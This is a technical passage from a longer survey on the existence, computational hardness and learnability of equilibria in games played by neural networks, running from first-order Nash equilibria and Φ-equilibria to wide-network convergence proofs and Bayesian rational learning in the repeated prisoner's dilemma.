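If player 2 draws $y$ uniformly from the interval, $y^n$ averages $1/(n+1)$, so every term is zero and player 1 earns 0 whatever it chooses. Under any other distribution, some power of $y$ has a different average, so player 1's expected payoff is not zero for every $x$. That payoff still averages zero over the interval, so it must be positive for some $x$. Player 2 can therefore avoid a loss only by drawing uniformly from the whole interval, which means randomizing over infinitely many numbers. The same reasoning applies to player 1. Coarse correlated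 equilibrium has the same requirement, because in a two-player zero-sum game each player's marginal distribution in such an equilibrium is an equilibrium strategy.

### Why first-order points are hard to find

First-order Nash equilibria always exist, and each player can check for one using the slope of its own payoff. In an ordinary finite game, each player's payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so first-order and full Nash equilibria are the same. Older results therefore imply that computing first-order equilibria is PPAD-hard in games that are not zero-sum. This argument does not cover zero-sum games, because linear programming solves the finite ones quickly.

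Daskalakis and colleagues studied points where neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving at most $\delta$. Let $G$ be the steepest slope of the payoff and $L$ the fastest rate at which the slope changes. If $\delta$ is below $\varepsilon/G$, every point qualifies, because neither player can gain $\varepsilon$ over so short a distance. If $\delta$ is below $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/L}$, at least one point always qualifies. To prove this, they let both players take a gradient step at once and return to the nearest permitted point if they leave the set. This update is a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. At that point, neither player's payoff slopes upward in any direction the player can move. If $\delta$ is about as large as the whole set, there may be no qualifying point, and deciding whether there is one is NP-hard even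 for a constant $\varepsilon$.

Their main result is that finding a solution in the middle range, where one always exists, is PPAD-complete, meaning that the problem is in PPAD and as hard as any other problem there. They also proved that an algorithm that can only query the payoff and its slope at chosen points may need exponentially many queries. Gradient descent can find an approximate local minimum of a single function with a number of queries proportional to $L/\varepsilon$, because each step lowers the function by some minimum amount and a bounded function cannot fall forever. With two opposed players, one player's step can undo the other's, so there is no similar measure of progress.

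However, the 2020 proof applies only if the constraints couple the players, so that the permitted values of $y$ depend on $x$. Such proofs use payoffs of the form $F(x)\cdot(x-y)$, where $F$ is a function whose fixed-point problem is hard. Player 1's slope is $F(x)$ plus a term proportional to $x-y$. A constraint that keeps $x$ close to $y$ makes this second term negligible, so any first-order point gives a solution to the hard problem. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) extended PPAD-hardness to payoffs that are non-concave for only one of the two players. Known algorithms solve such problems in polynomial time when the constraints are separate, so the hardness there must come from the coupling.

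Two networks that train against each other normally have separate constraints, because the bounds on one network's weights don't depend on the other's weights. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) settled this case by proving that finding a first-order Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is PPAD-hard even if every variable can take any value between 0 and 1.

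Many earlier hardness proofs for Nash equilibrium made one player imitate the other. This fails in a zero-sum game because if one player gains by matching, the other gains by escaping, as in the chase game. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead encode information in the distance between the players. They build the payoff from a logic circuit and give each player a group of variables for each wire. A wire carries a 1 if the two players' groups are far apart and a 0 if they are close. If the groups are close on a wire that should carry a 1, their positions solve a second hard problem, which is also built into the payoffs. Every first-order Nash equilibrium therefore solves one PPAD-hard problem or the other.

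Three months later, *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proved the matching result for queries. With separate constraints, any algorithm that sees only payoffs and slopes needs exponentially many queries in the number of variables, even if $1/\varepsilon$ grows only polynomially in the number of variables. The theorem does not depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD, and it holds even for algorithms with unlimited computing time between queries.

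All these results concern the worst case over smooth payoff functions, so individual games can still be easy. In the chase game, for example, any pair of equal numbers is a solution. Bernasconi and Castiglioni left open whether the problem stays hard when each player has only a few variables, or when every parameter except the number of variables is held constant. Some games that networks play have extra structure that removes the hardness.

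### Φ-equilibria

Since a single stable point may be too hard to find, Cai and colleagues turned to distributions over play. A deviation is a rule $\phi$ that replaces each strategy a player might use with another one. Let $\Phi_i$ be a set of deviations for player $i$. A joint distribution over play is an $\varepsilon$-approximate Φ-equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every $\phi$ in $\Phi_i$,

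$$\mathbb{E}\,[u_i(\phi(x_i), x_{-i})] \le \mathbb{E}\,[u_i(x_i, x_{-i})] + \varepsilon,$$

where $x_{-i}$ stands for the other players' strategies. With every rule of the form "always play this one strategy", it becomes a coarse correlated equilibrium. A larger set of deviations makes the requirement stricter.

A few well-chosen deviations can be enough to determine the average payoff. In the chase game, suppose player 1 can deviate only to "always 0" or "always 1", and player 2 only to "always 1/2". Let $A$ be player 1's average payoff. Player 1 cannot gain by switching, so $A$ is at least the average of $y^2$ and at least the average of $(1-y)^2$. These averages add up to at least 1/2, so $A$ is at least 1/4. Player 2 cannot gain by switching either, so $A$ is at most the average of $(x-\tfrac12)^2$, which never exceeds 1/4. So $A$ is exactly 1/4, the value of the game.

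If the set of deviations is finite, Cai and colleagues give an efficient learning algorithm. Each player runs it separately, using only its own payoffs. In every round, the player does the following:

1. It gives each deviation a probability, which is higher if the deviation would have earned more in past rounds.
2. Starting from any fixed strategy, it draws a deviation at random and applies it, then draws another and applies it to the result. It continues until it has a chain of $h$ strategies.
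3. It picks one strategy from the chain, all with equal probability, and plays it.
4. It works out what each deviation would have earned if applied to that strategy, and updates the probabilities.

Applying a random deviation to a random strategy in the chain has the same effect as moving one place along the chain, so the average payoff changes only because the first strategy drops out and a new one joins at the end. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this raises the average by at most $1/h$. The update rule in step 1 ensures that, over many rounds, no single deviation does much better than deviations drawn at random. Therefore, no deviation can do much better than the strategies the player used. An earlier method by Stoltz and Lugosi needed a distribution that random deviations leave exactly unchanged, which may be intractable to compute.

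If each of two players has 1,000 deviations, the bound of Cai and colleagues gives about 310,000 rounds for a 99 percent chance that no deviation gains more than 0.05 on average. With a million deviations each, the bound rises to about 490,000 rounds, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of deviations. But the computation in each round grows in proportion to the number of deviations, and the number needed to roughly cover every setting of a network's weights grows exponentially with the number of weights.

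### Small deviations

Cai and colleagues therefore studied infinite sets of deviations that move a strategy by at most $\delta$. In one set, each deviation shifts every strategy by the same amount in the same direction, returning to the nearest permitted point if the shift leaves the strategy set. In another, each deviation moves every strategy a small part of the way towards one fixed strategy. For both sets, it is enough for each player to use ordinary gradient descent. A third set contains all blends of a finite list of small deviations and requires a modified version of the sampling algorithm.

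They achieve an accuracy of order $\delta^2$. Within a distance $\delta$, a payoff differs from its linear approximation by at most $L\delta^2/2$, because its slope changes at a rate of at most $L$. Gradient descent has vanishing average regret when payoffs are linear, so after enough rounds a deviation of at most $\delta$ can gain at most about $L\delta^2/2$. In the chase game $L$ is 2, so this bound is $\delta^2$, which is exactly what player 1 can gain by a step of size $\delta$ from any point where $x = y$.

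Finer accuracy requires information about curvature. It is easy to tell whether a flat point is a peak or a valley when there is one variable, but with thousands the payoff may rise only along one particular combination of them. Cai and colleagues proved that finding such a direction can be as hard as finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network, which is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve an accuracy of order $\delta^{2+c}$ for any constant $c > 0$ against all deviations of size $\delta$. This holds even for a game with one player, so the difficulty comes from non-concave optimisation rather than strategic interaction.

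Small changes to the set of deviations can also matter. Suppose a shifted strategy stops where it first hits the boundary, instead of moving to the nearest permitted point. Gradient descent's regret can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if all payoffs are linear.

### Stability on average to first order

Daskalakis's slides propose a simple condition on a distribution of play, that the average slope of each player's payoff is close to zero, with an adjustment at the boundary. Gradient descent finds such a distribution efficiently. In the chase game, suppose play alternates between $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$. The slopes are 1.6 and −1.6 for both players, so they average zero and the condition holds. But player 2 loses 0.64 in each round, and would lose only 0.16 by always choosing 1/2. A small step towards 1/2 would help player 2 every time, but the condition only rules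 out gains from shifts in a constant direction.

*First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games* (Ahunbay, 2025) rules out many more deviations. The player chooses any smooth function $h$ of its strategy and considers a small move in the direction in which $h$ rises fastest. With $h(y) = -(y-\tfrac12)^2$, this is a move towards 1/2, so the alternating play above fails the test.

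Gradient ascent passes the test for every such $h$ in the long run. If a player steps by $\eta$ times its payoff slope, $h$ changes by approximately $\eta$ times the first-order gain from the deviation. Over $T$ steps, these changes sum to the final value of $h$ minus its initial value, which stays bounded. The average first-order gain is therefore at most a constant divided by $\eta T$, and shrinks to zero. Boundaries complicate the proof, but Ahunbay covers common strategy sets such as boxes and simplices. If $h$ depends on several players' strategies, the guarantee applies to the sum of their gains and requires them to use the same step sizes.

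Deviations that don't follow the slope of any function, such as a rotation, are harder to handle. If play keeps circling in the same direction, a deviation in that direction can keep gaining. Ahunbay's algorithm for these deviations must find a fixed point in every round, which is practical only in special cases such as linear rules.

*Expected Variational Inequalities* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) arrives at similar concepts from a more general problem. A solution to a variational inequality is a point $x$ such that $F(x)\cdot(x'-x) \ge 0$ for every permitted $x'$. If $F$ consists of the negated gradients of the players' payoffs, the solutions are the first-order Nash equilibria. A solution to the expected version is a distribution over points, and $F(x)\cdot(\phi(x)-x)$ only has to be at least $-\varepsilon$ on average for each deviation $\phi$ in a given set.

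If the deviations are linear, Zhang and colleagues can compute a solution in time polynomial in the number of variables and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, whereas the running time of the algorithms of Cai and colleagues and of Ahunbay grows with $1/\varepsilon$. The faster method uses the ellipsoid algorithm, which is slow in practice, so Zhang and colleagues also give a more practical method whose running time grows with $1/\varepsilon$. With quadratic deviations, the problem is already PPAD-hard. Approximate solutions exist even if $F$ jumps, provided the deviations change smoothly enough. This is useful for networks with piecewise linear units, whose slopes jump.

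### Infinite games with learnable payoffs

Another approach is to restrict the payoffs rather than weaken the concept of mixed equilibrium. MIT's lecture course *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2023) presents a theorem that Hanneke, Livni and Moran proved in 2021 for two-player zero-sum games in which every outcome is a win or a loss. Players may have infinitely many strategies, and the theorem does not require continuous payoffs or compact strategy sets.

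The obstacle to equilibrium is the game from the first section in which the larger number wins. A game contains a copy of size $k$ if we can list $k$ strategies for each player so that the player whose strategy has the higher position in their list wins, with ties always going to the same player. If the size of these copies is bounded, the game has an approximate mixed equilibrium for every level of accuracy, and the two players' guarantees equal the same number, the minimax value.

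This condition is equivalent to one from learning theory. Treat each strategy of player 1 as a rule that labels every strategy of player 2 as a win or a loss. A learner knows the set of rules but not which one applies, and must predict labels one at a time. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner. If the rules are 1,024 different cut-offs on a line, the adversary can force ten mistakes by always asking about the middle of the remaining range. With infinitely many cut-offs, it can force any number of mistakes. The equilibrium exists if the dimension is finite for both players. Daskalakis and Golowich extended the theorem to real-valued payoffs in 2021, using a corresponding measure of dimension.

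The condition is so demanding that even a classifier with one adjustable cut-off violates it. Suppose player 1 chooses a cut-off between 0 and 1, player 2 chooses a point in the same range, and player 2 wins if the point is at or above the cut-off. This game violates the condition because it contains copies of every size. Yet player 2 can win every time by choosing 1, so the game still has an equilibrium, and the condition is sufficient but not necessary for a single game to have one.

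Assos, Attias, Dagan, Daskalakis and Fishelson showed in 2023 how to compute these equilibria. Each player starts with a short list of strategies. The players take turns adding best responses to mixtures of the other's listed strategies, until neither can improve its value by more than $\varepsilon$. Each player ends up with a mixture of finitely many strategies, which a developer could in principle implement as a lottery over networks. However, the bound on the number of steps is exponential in the Littlestone dimension divided by $\varepsilon^2$. Hazan and Koren had shown in 2016 that exponential dependence on the dimension is unavoidable for methods that can only query best responses and payoffs. When the strategies are networks, computing each best response also requires training to a global optimum against a mixture of opponents, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

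### What each concept promises a player

A minimax strategy guarantees a player a minimum average payoff against any opponent. In the chase game, player 1 can choose 0 or 1 by coin toss before each round and earn at least 1/4 on average, whatever player 2 does. In every first-order Nash equilibrium, player 1 earns 0, the worst payoff in the game. Such an equilibrium guarantees only that a player would not gain much from a very small change in strategy.

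This assurance also depends on how the network turns weights into behaviour. Suppose the players set weights $w$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, and their numbers are $x = w^3$ and $y = v^3$. The available numbers and the payoffs are the same as before. But at $v = 0$, the slope of player 2's payoff in $v$ is zero whatever player 1 does, so $x = 1$, $y = 0$ is now a first-order Nash equilibrium. Player 2 loses 1 there, the most it can lose, and raising $v$ by 0.1 would reduce that loss by only about 0.002. The definition measures the size of a step in weights, and a small step in weights may change behaviour much less.

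In a Φ-equilibrium, none of the listed deviations would have earned a player much more, on average, against what the others actually did. If the list includes jumps to good strategies, this guarantee can be as good as that of a minimax strategy, as it is with the three deviations in the chase game. But finding those jumps required knowing the solution, and a developer who trains a large network does not know which distant weights to list. If the list contains only small deviations, the player may again earn 0 in every round.

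The guarantee for Φ-equilibria also applies to the whole record of play during training, but developers usually deploy only the final network. That network may do much worse than the average over the record. Outside zero-sum games, even a strategy drawn at random from the record has no guaranteed minimum payoff against an opponent who plays differently than in training.

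## Proofs that use the structure behind a neural network

The hardness proofs in the previous section allow the payoff to be any smooth function of the players' choices. When the players are neural networks, the payoff usually has more structure. It may be non-concave in the weights but linear, or at least concave, in the policy the weights produce, as with the toy network in the first section. Researchers call this property hidden convexity, and several recent proofs use it to establish guarantees that don't hold for non-concave games in general.

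### Matching pennies with one weight each

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ, and player 2 gets the opposite. Suppose player 1 has a single weight $w$ and plays heads with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, while player 2 has a single weight $v$ and plays heads with probability $q = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. This function, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Player 1's expected payoff is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$.

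The payoff is linear in $p$ but not concave in the weight $w$. If $q = 3/4$, player 1 earns −0.48 at $w = -4$ and 0 at $w = 0$. If the payoff were concave, player 1 would earn at least −0.24 at the midpoint, $w = -2$, but it earns −0.38.

This network can produce every blend of its policies, unlike the toy network in the first section. For example, weights of 2 and −1 give heads with probability 0.88 and 0.27, and a weight of 0.30 gives the average, 0.575. If each player's weight must lie between −5 and 5, the available probabilities form a closed interval, so the classical existence proof applies to the policies. The equilibrium is $p = q = 1/2$, which both players reach with a fixed weight of 0, and each player can guarantee itself an average payoff of 0.

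First-order Nash equilibria are also useful here, unlike in the chase game, because the only one is the true equilibrium. Player 1's slope in $w$ is $2p(1-p)(2q-1)$, which is zero only if $q = 1/2$, and player 2's slope is zero only if $p = 1/2$. The bounds add no other first-order points.

The players still do not converge to the equilibrium. If both take gradient steps of the same size at the same time, each joint step follows the tangent to a closed convex curve around the equilibrium, given by $\cosh w + \cosh v = \text{constant}$. The step therefore lands outside the curve, and the players drift away from the equilibrium.

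### One wide network instead of a lottery

Linear payoffs are not enough if the network cannot produce blends of its policies, as the toy network showed. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2021) deals with this problem by making the network larger. It covers two-player zero-sum games in which the payoff is concave in one network's output and convex in the other's.

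In a generative adversarial network, a blend means something different for each of the two networks. One network, the discriminator, gives each image a score, and a blend of two discriminators gives the average of their scores. The other, the generator, turns random noise into images, and a blend of two generators is a mixture, in which a coin toss decides which one makes the next image.

The proof has three steps:

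1. If players can use any average or mixture of networks of a given size, an equilibrium exists, because the set of blends is convex.
2. A finite blend comes close to this equilibrium. If we draw $K$ networks at random from the ideal blend, their average performance is probably close to the ideal against every opponent on a fine grid. The required $K$ grows roughly in proportion to the opponent's number of weights, and to $1/\varepsilon^2$ for an accuracy of $\varepsilon$.
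3. One wide network can replace the $K$ small ones. For an average, we place them side by side and combine their outputs in the last layer. For a mixture, we give the wide network a random number between 0 and 1, divide that range into $K$ parts, and let a different small network respond in each part.

The lottery from the first section, between toy networks with weights 0.21 and 0.79, works in the same way. A larger network could act like the 0.21 network when its random input is below 1/2, and like the 0.79 network otherwise. Gidel and colleagues point to a similar input in AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, which received a description of an opening sampled from human games.

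The theorem therefore gives a single pair of networks, not an average of several. If each has $p$ weights between $-R$ and $R$, there is a pair $(w^*, \theta^*)$ with

$$\max_{w}\varphi(w,\theta^*) - \min_{\theta}\varphi(w^*,\theta) \;\le\; \varepsilon + \frac{2\tilde L}{R},$$

where $\varphi$ is the payoff to the maximising player and $\tilde L$ measures how fast it changes with what the networks produce. But the maximum and minimum cover only smaller networks, with about $C\varepsilon\sqrt{p/\log(R\sqrt{p}/\varepsilon)}$ weights, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the game.

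This restriction is severe. If each player has a million weights between −100 and 100, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the pair is secure against opponents with about $27C$ weights. If the players have a billion weights each, the figure rises to about $760C$. An opponent with a network of the same size as the players' may still exploit either of them, so the pair need not be a restricted equilibrium.

The theorem also requires the payoff to be linear in what each network produces. The probability of winning a game meets this condition. So does the payoff of one common type of generative adversarial network, but not that of the original type. Networks that produce distributions must use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and take a single random number as input. Gidel and colleagues expect other units to work too, but they call extending the result to several random inputs very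 challenging.

The theorem does not provide a method for finding the pair. They trained networks with 16 random inputs on a smooth version of Colonel Blotto with three battlefields. The gain from a best response, averaged over 40 runs, fell during training. They searched for best responses by gradient ascent, so a better search might have found larger gains.

### When a small gradient means a nearly optimal payoff

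Proofs about learning need a link between the gradient, which a network can follow, and the payoff it is missing. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition provides one. A cost function $f$ with minimum $f^*$ satisfies it if, for some $\mu > 0$ and every $x$,

$$\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,(f(x) - f^*).$$

A small gradient then guarantees a cost close to the minimum. The function $x^2 + 3\sin^2 x$ is not convex, but it satisfies the condition with $\mu = 0.17$. Wherever its slope is below 0.1 in magnitude, its value is within 0.03 of the minimum. Under this condition, gradient descent with small enough steps shrinks the gap between the cost and its minimum by at least a constant factor at each step, which is called a linear rate. Player 1's cost in the chase game violates the condition, because its slope is zero wherever the numbers match.

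*Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games* (Chao and Etesami, 2026) extends the condition to $n$ players. Each player's cost must satisfy the inequality in that player's own variables, whatever the other players do. Every point where each player's gradient with respect to its own variables is zero is then a Nash equilibrium.

The condition does not guarantee that such a point exists, so Chao and Etesami assume that one does. For example, one player in the first section wanted the two players' weights to add up to 1, and the other wanted them to add up to 2. If each player's cost is the squared distance from their target, both satisfy the condition with $\mu = 2$, but they have no equilibrium unless the weights are bounded.

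There may also be several equilibria of very different quality. In one of their examples, two players share the cost

$$2(x_1x_2-1)^2 + 2(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

The cost is 0 at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. It is 2 at $(0,0)$, which is also an equilibrium because neither player can lower the cost alone.

The condition also does not ensure that players who follow their own gradients reach an equilibrium. Chao and Etesami prove that players who take turns at random converge at a linear rate, but only under a further condition on how each player's steps affect the others. The turn-taking method fails in a two-player example that does not meet this further condition. Their adaptive algorithm succeeds there, but each player's update uses the gradients of the other players' costs, which rivals would rarely share. Their applications include firms that choose how much to produce and controllers that steer a shared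 linear system.

Stronger results are possible in potential games, where a player who switches strategy gains in proportion to the change in a single function shared by all players, called the potential. *Learning Global Equilibria in Non-Concave Prospect Theoretic Games* (Krishnan K.S., Malfoy and colleagues, 2026) studies potential games between people who treat gains and losses differently and overweight small probabilities. If the potential satisfies a version of the PL condition for bounded strategies, the paper's algorithm converges at a linear rate to an equilibrium that maximises the potential. This rules out poor equilibria like $(0,0)$ above, because the condition applies to all players' choices jointly. However, Krishnan K.S. and colleagues assume the condition instead of deriving it from the players' psychology. The result also does not cover neural networks, because each player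 chooses a single number.

### A convergence guarantee for two wide networks

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) prove in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* that two networks can reach an equilibrium by taking gradient steps. They describe this as the first such result for games between two-layer networks, which have one hidden layer.

The payoff must be strongly convex in one network's outputs and strongly concave in the other's, meaning that its curvature never falls below some $\mu > 0$. The two networks may interact only through a term that is linear in each one's outputs. Matching pennies does not qualify because its payoff has no curvature in either player's probability, but adding a small penalty on the outputs would make it qualify.

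The chain rule gives the payoff's gradient in the weights as its gradient in the outputs multiplied by the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each weight. If the smallest singular value $\sigma$ of this matrix is above zero, any small change in the outputs can be produced by some change in the weights. The payoff then satisfies the PL condition in each player's weights, with constant $\mu\sigma^2$.

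Researchers had criticised earlier work on hidden convexity for assuming that $\sigma$ stays away from zero, when it can shrink towards zero during training. In a sigmoid, for example, the probability $p$ changes with the weight at a rate of $p(1-p)$. This rate is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, which makes the PL constant about 640 times smaller.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis therefore prove that $\sigma$ stays large enough. A wide network with random initial weights has a well-behaved Jacobian with high probability, and $\sigma$ can change only gradually as the weights move. They then bound the total distance the weights move during training and show that, in sufficiently wide networks, the weights stay in the region where $\sigma$ is safely positive.

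The theorem has these main conditions:

- **Width:** each hidden layer has at least about $\mu^2 n^3/d$ units, up to logarithmic factors, for $n$ training examples with $d$ inputs each.
- **Initialisation:** the initial weights come from Gaussian distributions with small enough variances.
- **Learning rule:** the players alternate, so the second responds to the weights that the first has just updated, and both use suitable fixed step sizes.
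- **Units and data:** the hidden units are smooth, which excludes ReLU, and the training inputs are well spread out.

With high probability, the networks then converge to an equilibrium at a linear rate. The number of steps grows with $1/\mu^3$, so a penalty one-tenth the size can require a thousand times as many steps.

The required layers are far wider than those used in practice. A layer with $n^3/d$ units and $d$ inputs has $n^3$ weights. Ignoring $\mu$ and the other constants, each player would need a billion weights for 1,000 training examples and 216 trillion for 60,000. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis regard architecture as the main gap between their theory and practice, because practical networks are usually deep and often not fully connected. They consider the initialisation close to standard methods and the alternating updates a mild assumption, although practitioners often train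 one player almost to a best response before updating the other. They report no experiments.

Their networks also end in a linear layer, so the outputs can be any numbers. A policy network normally ends in a softmax, which turns outputs into probabilities and flattens out near 0 and 1 like the sigmoid, so the theorem does not cover it directly.

Finally, the theorem assumes that an equilibrium exists. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cite Gidel and colleagues to support this, but Gidel and colleagues prove only approximate security against smaller networks. The width of the network is a better reason to accept the assumption. A network with more hidden units than training examples can generally produce any outputs on those examples, and a payoff with this curvature has exactly one equilibrium when the outputs are unrestricted.

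### Payoffs that depend on the whole pattern of play

In the stochastic games of the second section, each player's payoff is the sum of its rewards over time. Some goals can't be expressed this way. A robot that should divide its time evenly between rooms has no fixed reward per visit, because another visit to a room is worth less the more time it has already spent there. Imitating an expert and covering an area as a team are other examples. Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026) study such goals in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*. In their general utility Markov games, each player's payoff is a concave function of how often the players visit each state and take each action there, with later visits given less weight.

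The payoff is generally non-concave in the policy, and a player's best responses may not form a convex set, so the classical proof fails. Gemp and colleagues had proved existence for a narrower class in 2025 with a more general fixed-point theorem of Debreu's. Barakat and colleagues give a simpler proof based on gradient domination, which resembles the PL condition without the square:

1. Fix the other players' policies. Because the payoff is concave in the visit frequencies, a player gains no more from a new policy than it would if the payoff were replaced by its linear approximation.
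2. The linear approximation is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a fixed reward for each state and action. In such problems, the possible gain is at most a constant $C$ times the best first-order gain.
3. The approximation has the same slope as the true payoff at the current policy, so the bound also holds for the original game. Every first-order Nash equilibrium is therefore a full Nash equilibrium.
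4. The argument from Brouwer's theorem in the previous section shows that a first-order Nash equilibrium exists, so a full one does too.

The constant $C$ can be very large. If a game has 1,000 equally likely starting states and a discount factor of 0.99, the general bound on $C$ is 100,000. A first-order gain below one millionth then guarantees only that no player can gain more than 0.1.

The existence proof covers any number of players with conflicting or shared goals, but the learning guarantees cover only potential games. In these games, every player's possible gain goes to zero if the players take simultaneous gradient steps with exact gradients and a small enough step size. If they must estimate their gradients from samples, the number of samples needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ with a simulator that can start anywhere, and as $1/\varepsilon^5$ if they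 learn only from their own play. Halving the error then takes about 16 or 32 times as much data. The existence proof covers matching pennies, which is a general utility Markov game with one state, but the learning guarantees do not, because it is not a potential game.

### From policies back to weights

Barakat and colleagues let each player choose its action probabilities separately in every state. A network that shares weights between states usually cannot set them independently. In the hall-and-rooms game of the second section, Column had to use the same probability everywhere, and no equilibrium existed.

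*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, by Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), states the general objection in a footnote. In their game, one language model inserts errors into mathematical reasoning and another tries to detect them. By Glicksberg's theorem, the game has an equilibrium in policies. The footnote points out that a single set of weights may not produce those policies, that gradient training may not find such weights even if they exist, and that the paper does not claim to find them.

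The same paper adds penalties that make each payoff strongly concave in the player's own policy, and states that suitable gradient methods then converge at a linear rate. This does not answer the objection, because training updates the weights, and the payoffs are still non-concave in the weights. Even in policy space, strong concavity in each player's own policy does not guarantee that gradient methods converge. Suppose two players choose numbers $x$ and $y$ and receive $-x^2/2 + 3xy$ and $-y^2/2 + 3xy$. Both payoffs are strongly concave in the player's own number, but if the players start with equal non-zero numbers and each follows the gradient of their own payoff, they move away from the equilibrium at $(0,0)$.

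Whether any setting of the weights represents an equilibrium depends partly on how many inputs the network can receive. On a fixed list of training examples, a wide enough network can produce any outputs, so hidden convexity removes the problem. A language model has far more inputs. Llama 3.1 8B, which Juneja and colleagues trained for both roles, has about 8 billion weights and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. That vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token prompts, so the weights cannot set the response to each prompt independently. They may still be able to represent an equilibrium, but the proofs in this section do not show that they can.

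Training may fail to reach an equilibrium even when the weights can represent it, as in matching pennies. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis give the only guarantee here that covers both representation and training for neural networks. It applies to a finite set of examples and very wide networks.

### Checking the assumptions on a real system

A developer can check some of these assumptions directly, and can only hope to disprove others.

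| Assumption | Used by | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The payoff is linear or suitably curved in what the networks produce | Gidel and colleagues; Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis | Read it from the payoff formula, if known |
| Width, type of unit, initialisation and order of updates | Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis | Read them from the training code |
| Players can reach every state | Barakat and colleagues | Start some training games in each state, if there are few enough |
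| A small gradient implies a nearly optimal payoff | Chao and Etesami; Krishnan K.S. and colleagues | Search for a much better strategy where the gradient is small; finding one disproves the assumption |
| An equilibrium exists | Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis; Chao and Etesami | No general test; a proof for the particular game |

The Jacobian's smallest singular value is harder to monitor. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis consider it impractical to compute at every step, but a developer could compute it occasionally on a sample of the training data. Adding examples can lower this value but never raise it, so a value near zero on the sample would mean that the full Jacobian is also close to singular, while a large value would not rule that out.

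## Proofs about agents that learn correct beliefs about each other

The learning results in the previous section concern players who follow the slope of their own payoffs, without predicting what anyone else will do. Game theorists have also studied players who start with several hypotheses about their opponent's strategy and a probability for each. Such a player chooses whatever earns the most on average under those probabilities. After every round it updates them with Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the opponent's latest action under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

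Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that such players eventually predict each other accurately and play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. The players repeat the same game forever and see every action. Each knows its own payoffs, but not necessarily anyone else's, and gives less weight to payoffs in later rounds. A strategy gives the probability of each action after every possible history of play.

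Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes a "grain of truth", which in the two-player version means that each player assigns positive probability to the strategy the opponent has actually chosen.

### Three possible opponents in a prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Defecting always earns more in a single round, but in a repeated game it can provoke retaliation. Let each round count 0.9 times as much as the one before.

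A player considers three strategies that its opponent might use:

- **Always defect.**
- **Two rounds:** cooperate in the first two rounds, then defect forever.
- **Grim trigger:** cooperate in every round.

An opponent using either of the last two also defects forever once the player has defected. The player's beliefs change as follows if the opponent keeps cooperating:

| Rounds of cooperation seen | Always defect | Two rounds | Grim trigger |
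|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second round teaches the player nothing, because both remaining hypotheses predict cooperation.

Under the initial beliefs, no plan is worth more than cooperating for as long as the opponent does, which is worth 20.7 in total. Defecting from the start is worth 13.2. If both players have these beliefs, both therefore play grim trigger, which each had expected of the other with probability one half. After three rounds each is certain of the other's strategy, and they cooperate forever. This is an equilibrium of the repeated game, since a player who defected would earn 14 from that round on instead of 30.

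Now suppose that both players start with probabilities of 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. The best plan is to cooperate once and then defect, just before the opponent is likely to. This plan is worth 14.3, and continued cooperation is worth 13.0. Both players follow it, so in round 2 each sees a defection that had probability zero under all its remaining hypotheses, and Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero. The beliefs contained no grain of truth, because "cooperate once, then defect" was not among the three hypotheses.

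*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from Kalai and Lehrer that avoids this problem. The set of hypotheses contains grim trigger and, for every number $t$, a strategy that stops cooperating after $t$ rounds. Whatever probabilities a player gives these strategies, the set contains a best response.

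The theorem does not guarantee a good equilibrium. If both players initially assign probability 0.95 to "always defect", 0.03 to "two rounds" and 0.02 to grim trigger, each does best by defecting immediately. Their beliefs contain a grain of truth and turn out to be correct, but they earn 1 per round instead of 3.

### Why beliefs become accurate

It may seem odd that learning players can learn about each other, since each is trying to predict something that keeps changing. The argument runs as follows:

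1. An opponent that learns still has a fixed strategy in the repeated game. Its initial beliefs, its updating rule and its way of choosing actions together determine what it does after every history. Its behaviour changes from round to round, but this rule does not.
2. Suppose a player initially gives probability $w$ to the opponent's true strategy. The probability it gives to any record of play is then at least $w$ times the true probability.
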